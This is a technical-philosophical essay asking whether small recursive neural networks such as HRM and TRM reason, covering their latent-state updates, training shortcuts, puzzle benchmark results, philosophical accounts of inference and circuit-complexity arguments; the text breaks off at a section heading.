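# Does recursion in small neural networks amount to reasoning?

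## What are small recursive networks, and what happens in each step?

Small recursive networks are neural networks that apply the same weights many times to an internal state before they give an answer. They have roughly 5 to 30 million weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The language model DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion. The internal state, called the latent state, is an array of numbers that the network carries from one update to the next. A language model working on a hard problem usually writes a chain of thought first, which is intermediate text that a person can read. A small recursive network instead revises its latent state somewhere between a hundred and several hundred times, without writing it out as text, and then outputs a finished grid.

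Most of the discussion concerns two of these networks. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented the 27-million-parameter network of the same name, or HRM, in June 2025. Four months later, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, which has about 7 million parameters and scores higher. Both papers describe the process inside these networks as reasoning. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) examined the same process and concluded that HRM appears to guess. Because the disagreement is about what the loop does, it helps to know how the loop runs.

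Looping a network is an old idea. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) let a network learn how many computing steps to take between receiving an input and giving an output. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) applied this to the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It replaced the fixed stack of different layers with one block that repeatedly refines the representation of every position, with a learned rule for when to stop. HRM and TRM use both ideas and add a way to train a long loop with little compute and very little data. The design has since been applied beyond puzzles, and Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B* is a language model with a billion parameters, but the argument about reasoning started with the small puzzle solvers.

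### The three puzzle families

Wang and colleagues tested HRM on three kinds of grid puzzle, and Jolicoeur-Martineau tested TRM on the same three. The network receives a grid, flattened into a sequence with one symbol per cell, and must output another grid. A mostly correct grid gets no credit. The researchers train a separate network from random weights for each kind of puzzle, so "HRM" and "TRM" each refer to a design and training procedure, and the network that solves Sudokus has not been trained on mazes.

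*Sudoku-Extreme* consists of 9×9 Sudokus, in which every row, column and 3×3 block must contain the digits 1 to 9 exactly once. Each puzzle has one solution, and an answer counts only if every cell is correct. Wang and colleagues drew many of the puzzles from collections that Sudoku enthusiasts regard as exceptionally hard. They measured difficulty by how often *tdoku*, a fast conventional solver, has to guess and back up. It does so 22 times per puzzle on average, compared with 0.45 for Sudoku-Bench, another recent collection. Conventional programs can evidently solve these puzzles, but the benchmark tests whether a model can learn to solve them from few examples. The training set has 1,000 puzzles, each with 1,000 reshuffled copies that respect the rules, and the test set has 422,786.

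A *Maze-Hard* puzzle is a 30×30 maze whose shortest path from start to goal has a length above 110. There are 1,000 mazes for training and 1,000 for testing. Wang and colleagues count a path as correct if it is valid and no valid path is shorter. Scoring cell by cell against an answer key is stricter, because a maze can have several shortest paths and the key contains only the one the original search program returned, as Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) explain in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*. A network therefore has to learn the program's tie-breaking rule as well as how to find short paths. When Glass and colleagues trained TRM on rotated and mirrored mazes whose paths broke that rule, its accuracy was 11.7%, compared with 84.6% without rotated or mirrored copies. When they recomputed the paths for those mazes under the original rule, its accuracy was 94.5%.

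ARC-AGI is closer to an IQ test. Each task has its own unstated rule, illustrated by two or three pairs of example grids, and the solver must apply the rule to one or two new inputs. It gets two attempts at each input, and one of them must match the correct output grid exactly. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1. Because the rule changes from task to task, HRM and TRM add a puzzle identifier to each input. This is a learned code for the task and for the particular altered copy of it, such as one with colours swapped or the grid rotated. The training data includes the example pairs from the test tasks, but not the test answers. At test time, the network solves about 1,000 altered copies of each test input, reverses the alterations, and submits the two most common results.

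### One run of HRM

For a Sudoku, an input layer turns each of the 81 cells into a vector of 512 numbers, which together form an array x. HRM keeps two more arrays of the same shape, a fast state z_L (for "low-level") and a slow state z_H (for "high-level"). Together, these two arrays make up its latent state of about 83,000 numbers. Both start from random values that are chosen once and reused for every puzzle.

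Two Transformers of four layers each, f_L and f_H, do the updating. One cycle, in the notation of Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, looks like this:

```
z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x)      T times
z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)          once
```

The arrow means the result on the right replaces the value on the left. In the upper line, HRM adds the fast state, the slow state and the puzzle together, number by number, and passes the sum through the four layers of f_L. The output is the new fast state. After T updates, f_H combines the two states into a new slow state. The puzzle x does not appear in the lower line, so information about the clues reaches the slow state only through the fast state.

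N of these cycles make up one outer step, which the papers also call a segment or a supervision step. Wang and colleagues set both T and N to 2 for their main results, according to Jolicoeur-Martineau, and a copy of an HRM configuration file on Hugging Face has the same values. An outer step therefore consists of six updates in the order fast, fast, slow, fast, fast, slow. An output layer then uses the slow state to assign every cell a probability for each symbol, and the most probable symbol in each cell gives a complete answer. The next outer step starts with the fast and slow states from the end of the previous one and the same x. HRM takes at most 16 outer steps, so a full run produces 16 successive answers, the last of which is its final answer.

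Another output, the halting signal, estimates whether to stop. HRM computes two values from the slow state, one for halting and one for continuing. During training, a puzzle leaves the loop as soon as the halting value is larger, and a new puzzle replaces it. On Sudoku-Extreme, the average is under two outer steps per puzzle. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that all 16 steps run for the test scores, regardless of the signal. In the original experiments, the signal mainly saves training time.

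Wang and colleagues modelled the two speeds on the brain. They assign "slow, abstract planning" to the high-level module and "rapid, detailed computations" to the low-level one. The update rules fix only how often each state changes and what goes into each change. Training determines the rest, so only experiments on trained networks can show whether the slow state holds anything like a plan.

### Training a long loop cheaply

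The standard way to train a loop is backpropagation through time. The computer stores every intermediate state, compares the final answer with the correct one, and works backwards through all the updates to find how each weight contributed to the error. Together, these contributions form the gradient. Memory use grows with the number of updates and becomes a burden for a loop of nearly a hundred Transformer passes. HRM uses two shortcuts to avoid most of this memory use.

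Deep supervision means that training compares the answer with the correct one after every outer step, not only at the end. The network adjusts its weights at once, and the next outer step treats the inherited state as a given. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) has a compact formula for the hand-over. If h is the latent state, j numbers the outer steps and each step applies T updates, then

h₀⁽ʲ⁾ = sg(h_T⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾)

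where sg, for "stop gradient", passes the numbers on but blocks the backward calculation. The same paper reports that deep supervision seems to be a main driver of performance on Sudoku-Extreme and ARC-AGI-1.

Because the gradient is blocked between outer steps, no step gets credit for making a later step's task easier. Training pushes every step towards the full correct answer from whatever state it inherits, which Ren and Liu describe as training each step to solve the whole puzzle in one go. Any division of labour between early and late steps arises indirectly, because later steps receive states that earlier steps have already improved.

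The other shortcut, the one-step gradient, works inside the outer step. HRM runs the first four of its six updates without recording anything and computes the gradient only through the last fast update and the last slow one. This seems to discard most of the information about how the weights shaped the result, but Wang and colleagues justified it with an argument about fixed points.

A fixed point is a state that an update leaves unchanged. Press the cosine key of a calculator over and over (in radians) and the display settles near 0.739, because the cosine of that number is the number itself. It settles there from any starting value, so the result carries no memory of the route. Now write one update of the latent state as F, with weights θ, and suppose that the loop has settled at a state z\*:

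z\* = F(z\*, x; θ)

Differentiating both sides with respect to the weights, and solving for the derivative of z\*, gives

dz\*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

Here I is the identity matrix and J is the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to the state, which measures how strongly a small disturbance of the state survives one update. The right-hand side involves only the fixed point, so there is no need to store the earlier states. The inverse equals the series I + J + J² + … if the series converges. The one-step gradient keeps only the first term, an approximation that is accurate if J is small.

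The argument assumes that the state has settled and that disturbances near that point die out quickly. The idea comes from *Deep Equilibrium Models* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019), whose networks solve for the fixed point with a root-finding algorithm before differentiating. HRM instead performs a handful of updates, without such a solver, and treats the result as settled. This assumption also fails in practice, since Ren and Liu found trained HRMs that reach a correct Sudoku solution and then move away from it. Even if the latent state is stable, the grid decoded from it can contain mistakes, which makes the state a spurious fixed point.

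### What TRM changed, and why

Jolicoeur-Martineau disputed the fixed-point argument. With two cycles of two fast updates each, only four updates come before the ones the gradient passes through, and nothing guarantees that the states have settled by then. Wang and colleagues had supported the argument with a plot of how much the states change at each update. But the plotted run used seven cycles of seven fast updates each, far more than their experiments did, and the changes still stayed well above zero.

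TRM does not make this assumption. It runs the earlier cycles of the outer step without a gradient, to bring the state closer to the solution, and then computes the gradient through the whole of the last cycle. This takes more memory, but it matters more than any other change that Jolicoeur-Martineau tested. On Sudoku-Extreme, TRM solves 56.5% of the puzzles with the one-step gradient, barely more than HRM's 55.0%, and 87.4% with the gradient through a full cycle. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried to make the assumption hold by using a proper fixed-point solver, in the style of deep equilibrium models. Training became slower and the network generalised worse, which suggests that settling at a fixed point is not what makes the method work.

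The two states remain in TRM under a plainer description. Jolicoeur-Martineau noticed that the output layer, applied to HRM's slow state, produces a nearly complete Sudoku solution, while the fast state decodes to a jumble of repeated digits and blanks. So the slow state is simply the current draft answer, which TRM calls y, and the fast state is scratch space, z. There is one network f of two layers in place of HRM's two networks of four:

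```
z ← f(x + y + z)      n times
y ← f(y + z)          once
```

A single set of weights can revise both the scratch state and the draft because the input includes x only when the scratch state is being revised, which distinguishes the two tasks. Sharing the weights halved the number of parameters and raised accuracy from 82.4% to 87.4%. Using two layers and six inner updates instead of four layers and three updates raised accuracy from 79.5% to 87.4%, with about the same amount of computation. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorise the thousand training puzzles, but says no theory yet supports this. Keeping a running average of the weights, a common way to stabilise training, accounts for another 7.5 points.

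TRM also simplifies halting. HRM's "continue" value needs a second pass through the network at every training step. TRM has a single halting output, trained to predict whether the current answer is exactly right, and it stops working on a puzzle when the prediction turns positive. Accuracy with the old scheme was 86.1%, which is not meaningfully different from accuracy with the new one. According to the notes in a copy of HRM's code on Hugging Face, accuracy varies by about two points between runs on such small training sets.

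Later work has weakened Jolicoeur-Martineau's argument that the network needs separate y and z. The argument was that a single state would have to hold both the solution and the working, and the score did fall to 71.9% in a version with one state. But Glass and colleagues then built a one-state network, with the same size and amount of computation, that ended training at 91.2%. Some parts of its state change quickly and others slowly, and the output layer reads only the slow parts. They think the separate draft answer in TRM helps chiefly because it changes slowly and so discourages memorisation. If they are right, "draft" and "scratch space" are convenient names for two speeds of change, and they are a poor basis for a theory of how the network thinks.

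### Effective depth

A Transformer is deep in proportion to the number of layers that data pass through in sequence. For a looped network, Jolicoeur-Martineau counts a layer again every time the loop reuses it, and calls the total the effective depth. The settings for TRM are two layers, six updates of z and one of y per cycle, and three cycles per outer step:

2 layers × (6 + 1) updates × 3 cycles = 42 layers per outer step

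Over 16 outer steps, TRM applies 672 layers, all repetitions of the same two. HRM has four layers per network, so it applies 4 × (2 + 1) × 2 = 24 layers per outer step and 384 over a full run. The settings vary slightly between studies. Glass and colleagues run TRM on mazes with four updates of z instead of six, which gives 30 layers per outer step and 480 over a full run.

These totals describe the computation at test time. During training, the gradient passes through only part of each outer step. In TRM it passes through the last cycle, which is 14 of the 42 layers, and in HRM it passes through 8 of 24.

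Depth also doesn't explain why TRM beats HRM. Jolicoeur-Martineau ran both on Sudoku-Extreme with different amounts of looping. HRM scored at most 62.3% across seven settings, the deepest of which had 168 layers per outer step. The shallowest TRM, with about six layers per outer step, scored 63.2%. More looping helps TRM up to a point. Its accuracy rises to 87.4% at 42 layers, then falls to 84.2% at 72.

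### The scores claimed in 2025

The table gives the original results in percent, as Jolicoeur-Martineau compiled them. "Attention" lets each position in a Transformer draw on the others; one version of TRM replaces it with a simpler mixing layer. The first row is for an ordinary Transformer of HRM's size that answers in one pass.

| Network | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
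|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one pass | 27M | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27M | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 7M | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 5M on Sudoku, 19M elsewhere | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

TRM's best results come from two different networks. One solves 87.4% of the Sudokus but none of the mazes, while the other does well on mazes and ARC-AGI but solves only 74.7% of the Sudokus. Wang and colleagues' abstract describes HRM's performance on complex Sudokus and large mazes as "nearly perfect", but when trained on 1,000 examples, HRM fails on almost half the Sudokus and a quarter of the mazes. For some of their analyses, they used a far larger set of 3.8 million Sudokus.

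Both papers also compare their networks with 2025 language models. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini-high solved none of the hard Sudokus or mazes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0% on ARC-AGI-1, below HRM and TRM. Grok-4 scored 66.7%, well above both. In the Sudoku and maze comparison, the language models were general models queried through their public interfaces, while the small networks had trained on a thousand puzzles of the same kind as the test puzzles. The comparison therefore shows how much a tiny specialized network can learn, but gives little evidence about which kind of system reasons better.

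TRM's Sudoku result has held up to retraining. Using a slightly modified recipe, Glass and colleagues got a peak score of 88.3%, averaged over two runs, but the two runs had dropped to 70.0% and 84.6% by the end of training. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* re-examined which components of HRM its ARC-AGI score depends on.

### "Reasoning" and "thinking" in the original papers

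Wang and colleagues open by defining reasoning as "the process of devising and executing complex goal-oriented action sequences", and they say HRM does this without spelling out the steps. Guan Wang, the paper's first author and the founder of Sapient Intelligence, went further in a company announcement, saying, "Our model actually thinks and reasons like a person" (Barchart, *Sapient Intelligence Open-Sources Hierarchical Reasoning Model*).

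Jolicoeur-Martineau drops the comparison with the brain but still describes the network as reasoning. The scratch state z is the "latent reasoning feature", and it "acts similarly as a chain-of-thought", because without it the network would lose track of how it had arrived at its current draft. Elsewhere in the paper, "reasons" means little more than "computes". Jolicoeur-Martineau writes that HRM "effectively reasons over" 384 layers, but any deep image classifier also reasons in that sense.

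## What must a process do to count as reasoning?

If reasoning means only computation, HRM and TRM clearly reason, so the question is interesting only under a stricter standard. Philosophers have proposed several, mostly with people in mind. They disagree about whether reasoning must be conscious and about how it differs from one thought merely causing another, but their accounts share some features that an experiment could look for in a machine.

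### Slow thinking

The standard used in papers on recursive models comes from psychology. Dual-process theories divide thinking into two kinds, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1 and System 2. System 1 is quick, automatic and nearly effortless, as when someone sees that one object is further away than another. System 2 takes attention and effort, as when someone checks a complex logical argument. Wang and colleagues' fast and slow modules resemble this division, and a network that loops takes many more sequential steps than one that answers in a single pass.

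HRM's "slow" state only loosely resembles Kahneman's slow thinking, though. It is slow only in that it changes less often than the other state. Kahneman's slow thinking demands concentration and often comes with a feeling of choice. A pocket calculator takes many serial steps to do a long division, but it doesn't concentrate or feel that it is choosing.

Some thinking also fits neither system neatly. In *What is inference?*, the philosopher Boghossian (2012) describes someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. The thought is conscious and voluntary, like System 2, but quick and easy, like System 1. Boghossian calls it "System 1.5". If it counts as reasoning, and it is hard to see why it wouldn't, then reasoning doesn't have to be slow or effortful. A defender of the dual-process standard can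 reply that effort is still a useful sign of reasoning, because people need it for problems that their automatic responses can't handle. But that claim is weaker, and it doesn't involve language or explicit rules.

### What separates an inference from one thought causing another

Boghossian uses the rain example to ask what makes a change of belief an inference. The thinker must take the first thought as a reason to believe the second. It isn't enough for the first to precede the second, or even to cause it. A habitually depressed person might think "I am having so much fun", and this might directly cause the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. Even if this happened every time, the person wouldn't have inferred the suffering from the fun, because they don't take having fun as a reason to believe that there is suffering.

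He calls the missing requirement the Taking Condition. To infer a conclusion, a thinker must take the premises to support it and must draw it because of that. The premises need not actually support the conclusion, so bad inferences still count.

This explains why some leaps don't seem to be inferences. Suppose someone claims to infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the Peano axioms, the basic assumptions of arithmetic, without knowing the proof. Boghossian denies that this could be an inference, even though the axioms and the theorem are true, because an ordinary person can't see the axioms as supporting the theorem. (He makes an exception for people like the mathematician Ramanujan, who found far more things obvious than most people do.) A network that jumped from the clues of a hard Sudoku to the finished grid would raise a similar doubt, because a correct grid follows from the clues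 but doesn't show that anything in the network connected the two.

Boghossian's standard requires consciousness. It covers reasoning that a person does knowingly and excludes whatever "sub-personal" mechanisms do. The thinker doesn't have to put the premises into words or state the rule. For example, a child playing hide-and-seek is reasoning when she sees a friend's bicycle against a tree and works out that the friend must be behind the hedge instead. Under this standard, no measurement of HRM's latent state could show that it reasons unless there were already grounds for treating the network as a conscious thinker.

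The trouble is to say what the taking consists of. It looks like a further belief, namely that the premises support the conclusion. Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, had found the problem with this in 1895. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has a tortoise accept two premises and decline to draw the conclusion:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
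- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles asks the tortoise to grant another statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise grants it, Achilles writes it in his notebook, and the tortoise asks why it must now accept Z. Achilles answers that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The tortoise grants that too, as D, and asks again. Months later the notebook has more than a thousand entries, and the tortoise still hasn't accepted Z. Each new statement only adds a premise, and adding premises can't replace the step of drawing the conclusion from them, which a thinker has to take at some point.

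Boghossian accepts the lesson and looks for another kind of taking. A background belief that isn't a premise would avoid the regress, but it differs from a premise only in that the thinker doesn't base the conclusion on it, and basing is what he set out to explain. He then considers whether inferring means following a rule, and finds that this is circular too. To follow the rule "answer every email at once", I have to notice that an email has arrived and infer that I should answer it now. If every inference required following a rule, each would require another inference first, and nobody could ever make one.

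An automatic mechanism could apply the rule without any inference, but on Boghossian's view the person would then not be reasoning. He concludes that inference is rule-following and that rule-following cannot be analyzed further. He would rather accept this than give up the idea that people reason, but it leaves an experimenter with little to look for. In later work he grants that quick inferences such as the rain example seem to involve no separate state of taking. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) drops the Taking Condition and proposes that an account of inference should instead explain a relative of Moore's paradox (the oddity of asserting something while denying that one believes it).

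John Broome, another philosopher, keeps rule-following in his account of reasoning and tries to explain it. In *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, he describes reasoning as a rule-following operation on the contents of one's attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions. For example, someone who believes that platypuses lay eggs, and that if they lay eggs they are not mammals, concludes that platypuses are not mammals. The operation works on what the beliefs mean, not on symbols that stand for them. The thinker need not say anything, even silently, or know what the rule is, just as people speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar. The rule can even be a fallacy, in which case the person is reasoning badly. Broome restricts his account to conscious reasoning but expects that unconscious reasoning exists as well.

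In this account, a disposition to derive the conclusion gets the thinker past the tortoise's regress. Broome (2016), in *Responses*, is willing to call that disposition an implicit belief that the premises imply the conclusion, but he denies that its being a belief makes the process reasoning. He is answering Philip Pettit, who argued that a robot cannot reason if it cannot ask itself whether one proposition is consistent with another.

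Boghossian objects that a disposition is only a tendency to behave in a certain way, whereas a rule guides people and they can fail to follow it. Broome replies with the example of someone adding up a long column of numbers. The total seems right to them, but they recognise that it could be wrong, so they add the column again. The standard is the total they would reach most often over many attempts, so a different total on any one attempt is a mistake. He thinks a world of causes contains no guidance beyond this.

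I find this reply persuasive as far as it goes, and it makes room for machines in a way that Boghossian's account does not.

 

A machine can have dispositions, and it can have a stable answer that individual runs can differ from. It is less clear what in a machine would count as an answer seeming right. The closest thing in TRM is the halting signal, its prediction of whether the current answer is correct.

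### Reasoning without logical steps

These accounts treat reasoning as moving from premises to a conclusion. Gilbert Harman thought this view owed too much to logic. In *Logic and Reasoning*, he describes reasoning as a procedure for revising one's beliefs, rather than an argument or proof, and in *Change in View* (1986) he extends this to intentions. Someone who believes that it rained, and that if it rained the streets are wet, may then see that the streets are dry. The three beliefs can't all be true, but logic doesn't settle which one to give up. It also doesn't settle which consequences are worth drawing. Any set of beliefs has infinitely many consequences, and Harman points out in *Notes on Practical Reasoning* (2011) that inference takes time and uses limited resources.

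Harman argues that people may present their reasoning as a linear argument even when the process was parallel. He thinks reasoning involves constraint satisfaction, in which many beliefs adjust to one another at once until they fit together. He cites simulated trials in which participants first gave their opinions on general matters, such as how far to trust a certain kind of eyewitness identification, and then considered a difficult case. They split over the verdict, but both sides were very confident, and their opinions on the general matters had shifted to fit their verdicts. If they had reasoned step by step from premises to conclusion, the conclusion would not have changed the premises.

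Harman's account suits small recursive networks better than the others. A Sudoku is a set of constraints, and HRM updates the vectors for all 81 cells together. On Harman's account, reasoning doesn't require language, explicit rules or consciousness. He doubts that anyone is ever conscious of the activity of reasoning, as opposed to its results.

Harman himself says that it is difficult to tell unconscious reasoning from the unconscious computation behind perception, so his account may not exclude the image classifier. He could reply that psychologists study unconscious reasoning productively without a sharp boundary, and that there may not be one. But his account is about changes in beliefs and plans, so anyone applying it to HRM would still have to show that the model's latent state contains something that works like a belief.

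A reasoner doesn't have to believe the premises, either. Wright (2012), replying to Boghossian, notes that people infer from suppositions, and even from claims they think are false, to show that they are false. For example, a Sudoku player might suppose that a cell contains a 4, find that this puts two 7s in one row, and rule out the 4. So a process can involve guessing and still be reasoning, depending on what it then does with the guess.

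### Right answers from the wrong process

Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that sensible answers aren't enough to show intelligence, because it also matters how they are produced. He imagines a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation. Its programmers have written out every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies are sensible. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin that way, picks one, and types the next line. It repeats this for each new sentence, matching the whole conversation so far. Its replies are as sensible as a person's, whatever the questioner says. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

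The machine could never exist, because it would have to store more conversations than there are particles in the universe. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that people exchange a hundred sentences an hour, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the concept of intelligence means.

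A better objection adds a condition to the definition. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. If intelligence requires producing sensible answers without such an explosion, the conversation machine no longer qualifies. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the new condition is about internal processing. He also describes a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in their body. It solves the same equations over and over, with no explosion of search, and he thinks it arguably isn't intelligent. This example is less convincing than the conversation machine, and many readers will feel that a perfect simulation of a person thinking does think.

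Block's only stated requirement for intelligence is a "richness" of processing, which may involve general principles of problem solving. He doesn't require language, consciousness or explicit rules, and he allows that Martians with very different mental machinery could be intelligent. He also holds that a machine's intelligence would be its own, not its designers', if they gave it general ways to learn and solve problems.

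His argument matters for puzzle benchmarks because they cover far fewer cases than conversation does. A table of the solutions to the Sudoku-Extreme test set would fit on an ordinary computer and score 100%. To distinguish such a table from a solver, we need to know more than the score. We need to know something about how the system produced its answers, or at least which answers it had available beforehand.

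### Five criteria

The accounts differ over consciousness, which nobody knows how to measure in a network. They overlap on other features, five of which can be tested experimentally.

The first requirement is *dependence*, meaning that later steps depend on earlier ones. Reasoning needs at least this to differ from a series of separate attempts, and the leap from the Peano axioms to Fermat's theorem lacks it. A network fails this requirement if it could skip its early steps and still produce the same later ones.

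*Causal content* is more demanding, because it requires the intermediate states to carry content that causes the answer. The depressed person's thoughts have content, and one causes another, but the first doesn't support the second as an inference requires. Broome's operation on contents is meant to supply that support. In a Sudoku solver, a state might carry the information that a certain cell cannot contain a 4. Changing that information should change the answer in the way the rules of Sudoku require. An observer's reading the information into the state isn't enough, since some philosophers argue that under a loose enough reading any system computes anything.

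By *transfer* I mean that the procedure works on new cases.

 

Boghossian observes that someone who can draw the conclusion about rain can also draw one of the same form about an exotic kind of space-time, even if they know almost nothing about the physics. People don't learn such inferences one at a time, whereas a lookup table contains only the cases someone put into it.

*Error correction* means that the process detects and corrects errors. Broome's adder checks the total, Harman's reasoner gives up a belief that no longer fits, and Wright's reasoner drops a supposition that leads to a contradiction. For a machine, "detects" can only mean that some part of its state differs depending on whether the answer is right or wrong, and that this difference causes the correction.

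Finally, *effort scaling* means that effort grows with difficulty. It follows from Harman's remark that inference takes time, and it is what remains of the dual-process standard once effort is treated as only a symptom of reasoning. Difficulty must be judged relative to the system, because a problem that takes most people an hour may have taken Ramanujan a moment.

These criteria are better understood as evidence of reasoning than as a definition of it, and the evidence is stronger when a process meets several of them at once. The rain inference is a single easy step, so it offers little chance to observe error correction or effort scaling, and for Boghossian a machine could meet all five criteria and still not reason.

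### Newton's method and three other systems

Newton's method for finding the square root of 2 is a useful test case because it is so simple. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly replaces it:

x ← x − (x² − 2) / 2x

Here x² − 2 measures how far the square of the guess is from 2, and the method uses this error to improve the guess. The formula simplifies to the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, the method gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422, and the true value is 1.41421 to five decimal places. Once a guess is close, each update roughly doubles the number of correct digits.

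Each guess depends on the one before, so the method has dependence. It also transfers, since replacing the 2 with any other positive number gives that number's square root. It corrects errors. If someone replaces 1.5 with 3, the next guesses are 1.8333, 1.4621, 1.4150 and 1.41421. With a rule for stopping, its effort also grows with difficulty. From a starting guess of 1, it takes three updates to come within a thousandth of the square root of 2, and thirteen to come that close to the square root of a million. If it always ran for a fixed number of updates, as HRM does in its original tests, its effort would not grow with difficulty.

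It is doubtful whether the method meets the requirement of causal content. Replacing 1.5 with 3 only delays the answer, but replacing it with −1.5 leads to −1.41421, the other square root. The sign of the guess therefore affects the final result, but its size does not. Every intermediate state is also a rough version of the answer. None is a reason for the answer in the way that "this cell can't be a 4" is a reason to write a 7 somewhere else.

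A lookup table for Sudoku goes straight from a puzzle to its stored solution, so it has no intermediate steps to examine. A backtracking program puts a digit that breaks no rule into an empty cell, then moves on to the next cell. When no digit fits, it goes back and changes an earlier one. Its intermediate states are partial solutions, and each digit restricts the digits that can follow. A person solving a Sudoku may do much the same, while also spotting patterns and crossing out possibilities.

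| | Lookup table | Newton's method | Backtracking program | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Causal content | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Transfer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Error correction | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Effort scaling | No | Yes, with a stopping rule | Yes | Yes |

Few people would say that Newton's method thinks, yet it meets four of the criteria and part of the fifth. It also fits the everyday standard Ren and Liu use, that reasoning approaches the solution gradually. It fits that standard better than the backtracking program, which may fill half the grid and then erase most of it. A person working from a supposition may do the same. Whether a recursive network gradually improves its answer therefore does not show whether it reasons.

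### Disagreements about the word and about the facts

The backtracking program meets every criterion, but people will still disagree about whether it reasons. They can agree on each line of its code and each digit it writes, so their disagreement is about what the word "reasoning" means. The same is true of disputes over whether reasoning has to be conscious, at least when both sides agree that the system isn't conscious.

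Much of the disagreement about HRM and TRM is about facts. Nobody wrote the procedure that these networks follow, so researchers have to test whether their latent states contain anything like "this cell can't be a 4", whether changing that information changes the answer, and whether the procedure works on puzzles unlike those in training. Whether larger networks memorise their training puzzles, as Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects, is also a factual question. If they do, they are closer to the lookup table than their many steps suggest.

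Block considers the complaint that he is merely giving "intelligent" a new meaning, and replies that a word can name a natural kind, as "gold" does. People may then discover that something passes all the usual tests but doesn't belong to that kind. If "reasoning" works like this, with human reasoning as the standard example, what the word covers depends partly on how people actually reason. If Harman is right that people mostly reason by unconscious, parallel adjustment, a network that settles on a Sudoku solution all at once might have more in common with them than a program that works through the puzzle cell by cell.

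## What is the case for calling repeated latent updates reasoning?

The best case for calling repeated latent updates reasoning starts with the problems they are used to solve. Suppose five cups stand in a row and a list describes 64 shuffles. Where the last shuffle moves a particular cup depends on where the previous one left it, and so on back to the start. Nobody can see the final order at a glance, and most people would say they had to work it out. A defender of HRM and TRM can argue that hard Sudokus and mazes are problems of this kind, that looping a small network lets it take many dependent steps with few parameters, and that working something out consists mostly of taking such steps.

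### Why depth matters

Complexity theorists use circuits to study dependent steps. A circuit connects inputs to an output through simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of some fixed depth can decide for inputs of every length, using majority gates as well and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can't decide anything outside TC⁰ in a single pass if its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length. Most complexity theorists believe that the cup problem lies outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, such a Transformer can't track the cups through lists of every length in a single pass, regardless of how it is trained.

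Looping lets a network's depth grow with the size of the problem. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, show that if the number of loops grows in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input, looped Transformers decide exactly the problems in TC¹, the class whose circuits can grow in depth at the same rate. With (log n)ᵏ loops, they decide exactly those in TCᵏ. The cup problem is in TC¹ because each pair of neighbouring shuffles can be combined into one. Repeated pairing reduces 64 shuffles to 32, then 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so six rounds are enough. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, proved that a single Transformer layer can do this if it runs about log₂ n times. Xu and Sato trained looped Transformers on a problem of this type with 64 elements. Accuracy was 0.8% with four loops, which is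 what guessing among the 120 arrangements of five cups would give, and 100% with six.

However, the theorems allow a different network for each input length, with longer vectors and more loops for longer inputs. A trained TRM stays the same size and is mathematically a network with 672 layers, so it has the same limits as any other fixed-depth network. The theorems also don't apply to 9×9 Sudokus alone, because there are only finitely many of them and a large enough table could list all their solutions.

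The defender can reply that 672 layers is a lot of depth for 7 million parameters, and that a looped network can run past its usual stopping point without new weights. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two trained TRMs on 1,000 especially hard Sudokus for 512 outer steps instead of 16. The share of puzzles solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for the version with attention, and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the version without. They count a puzzle as solved from the first step at which the whole grid is right. This hardly inflates the attention version's score, since 859 of its 875 solutions never changed afterwards and the other 16 were correct again by step 512. Many of the failures at step 16 were therefore unfinished runs. The result shows that TRM can use extra depth, but a process that kept trying at random until something worked would also solve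 more puzzles if it ran longer.

### Filling in the dead ends

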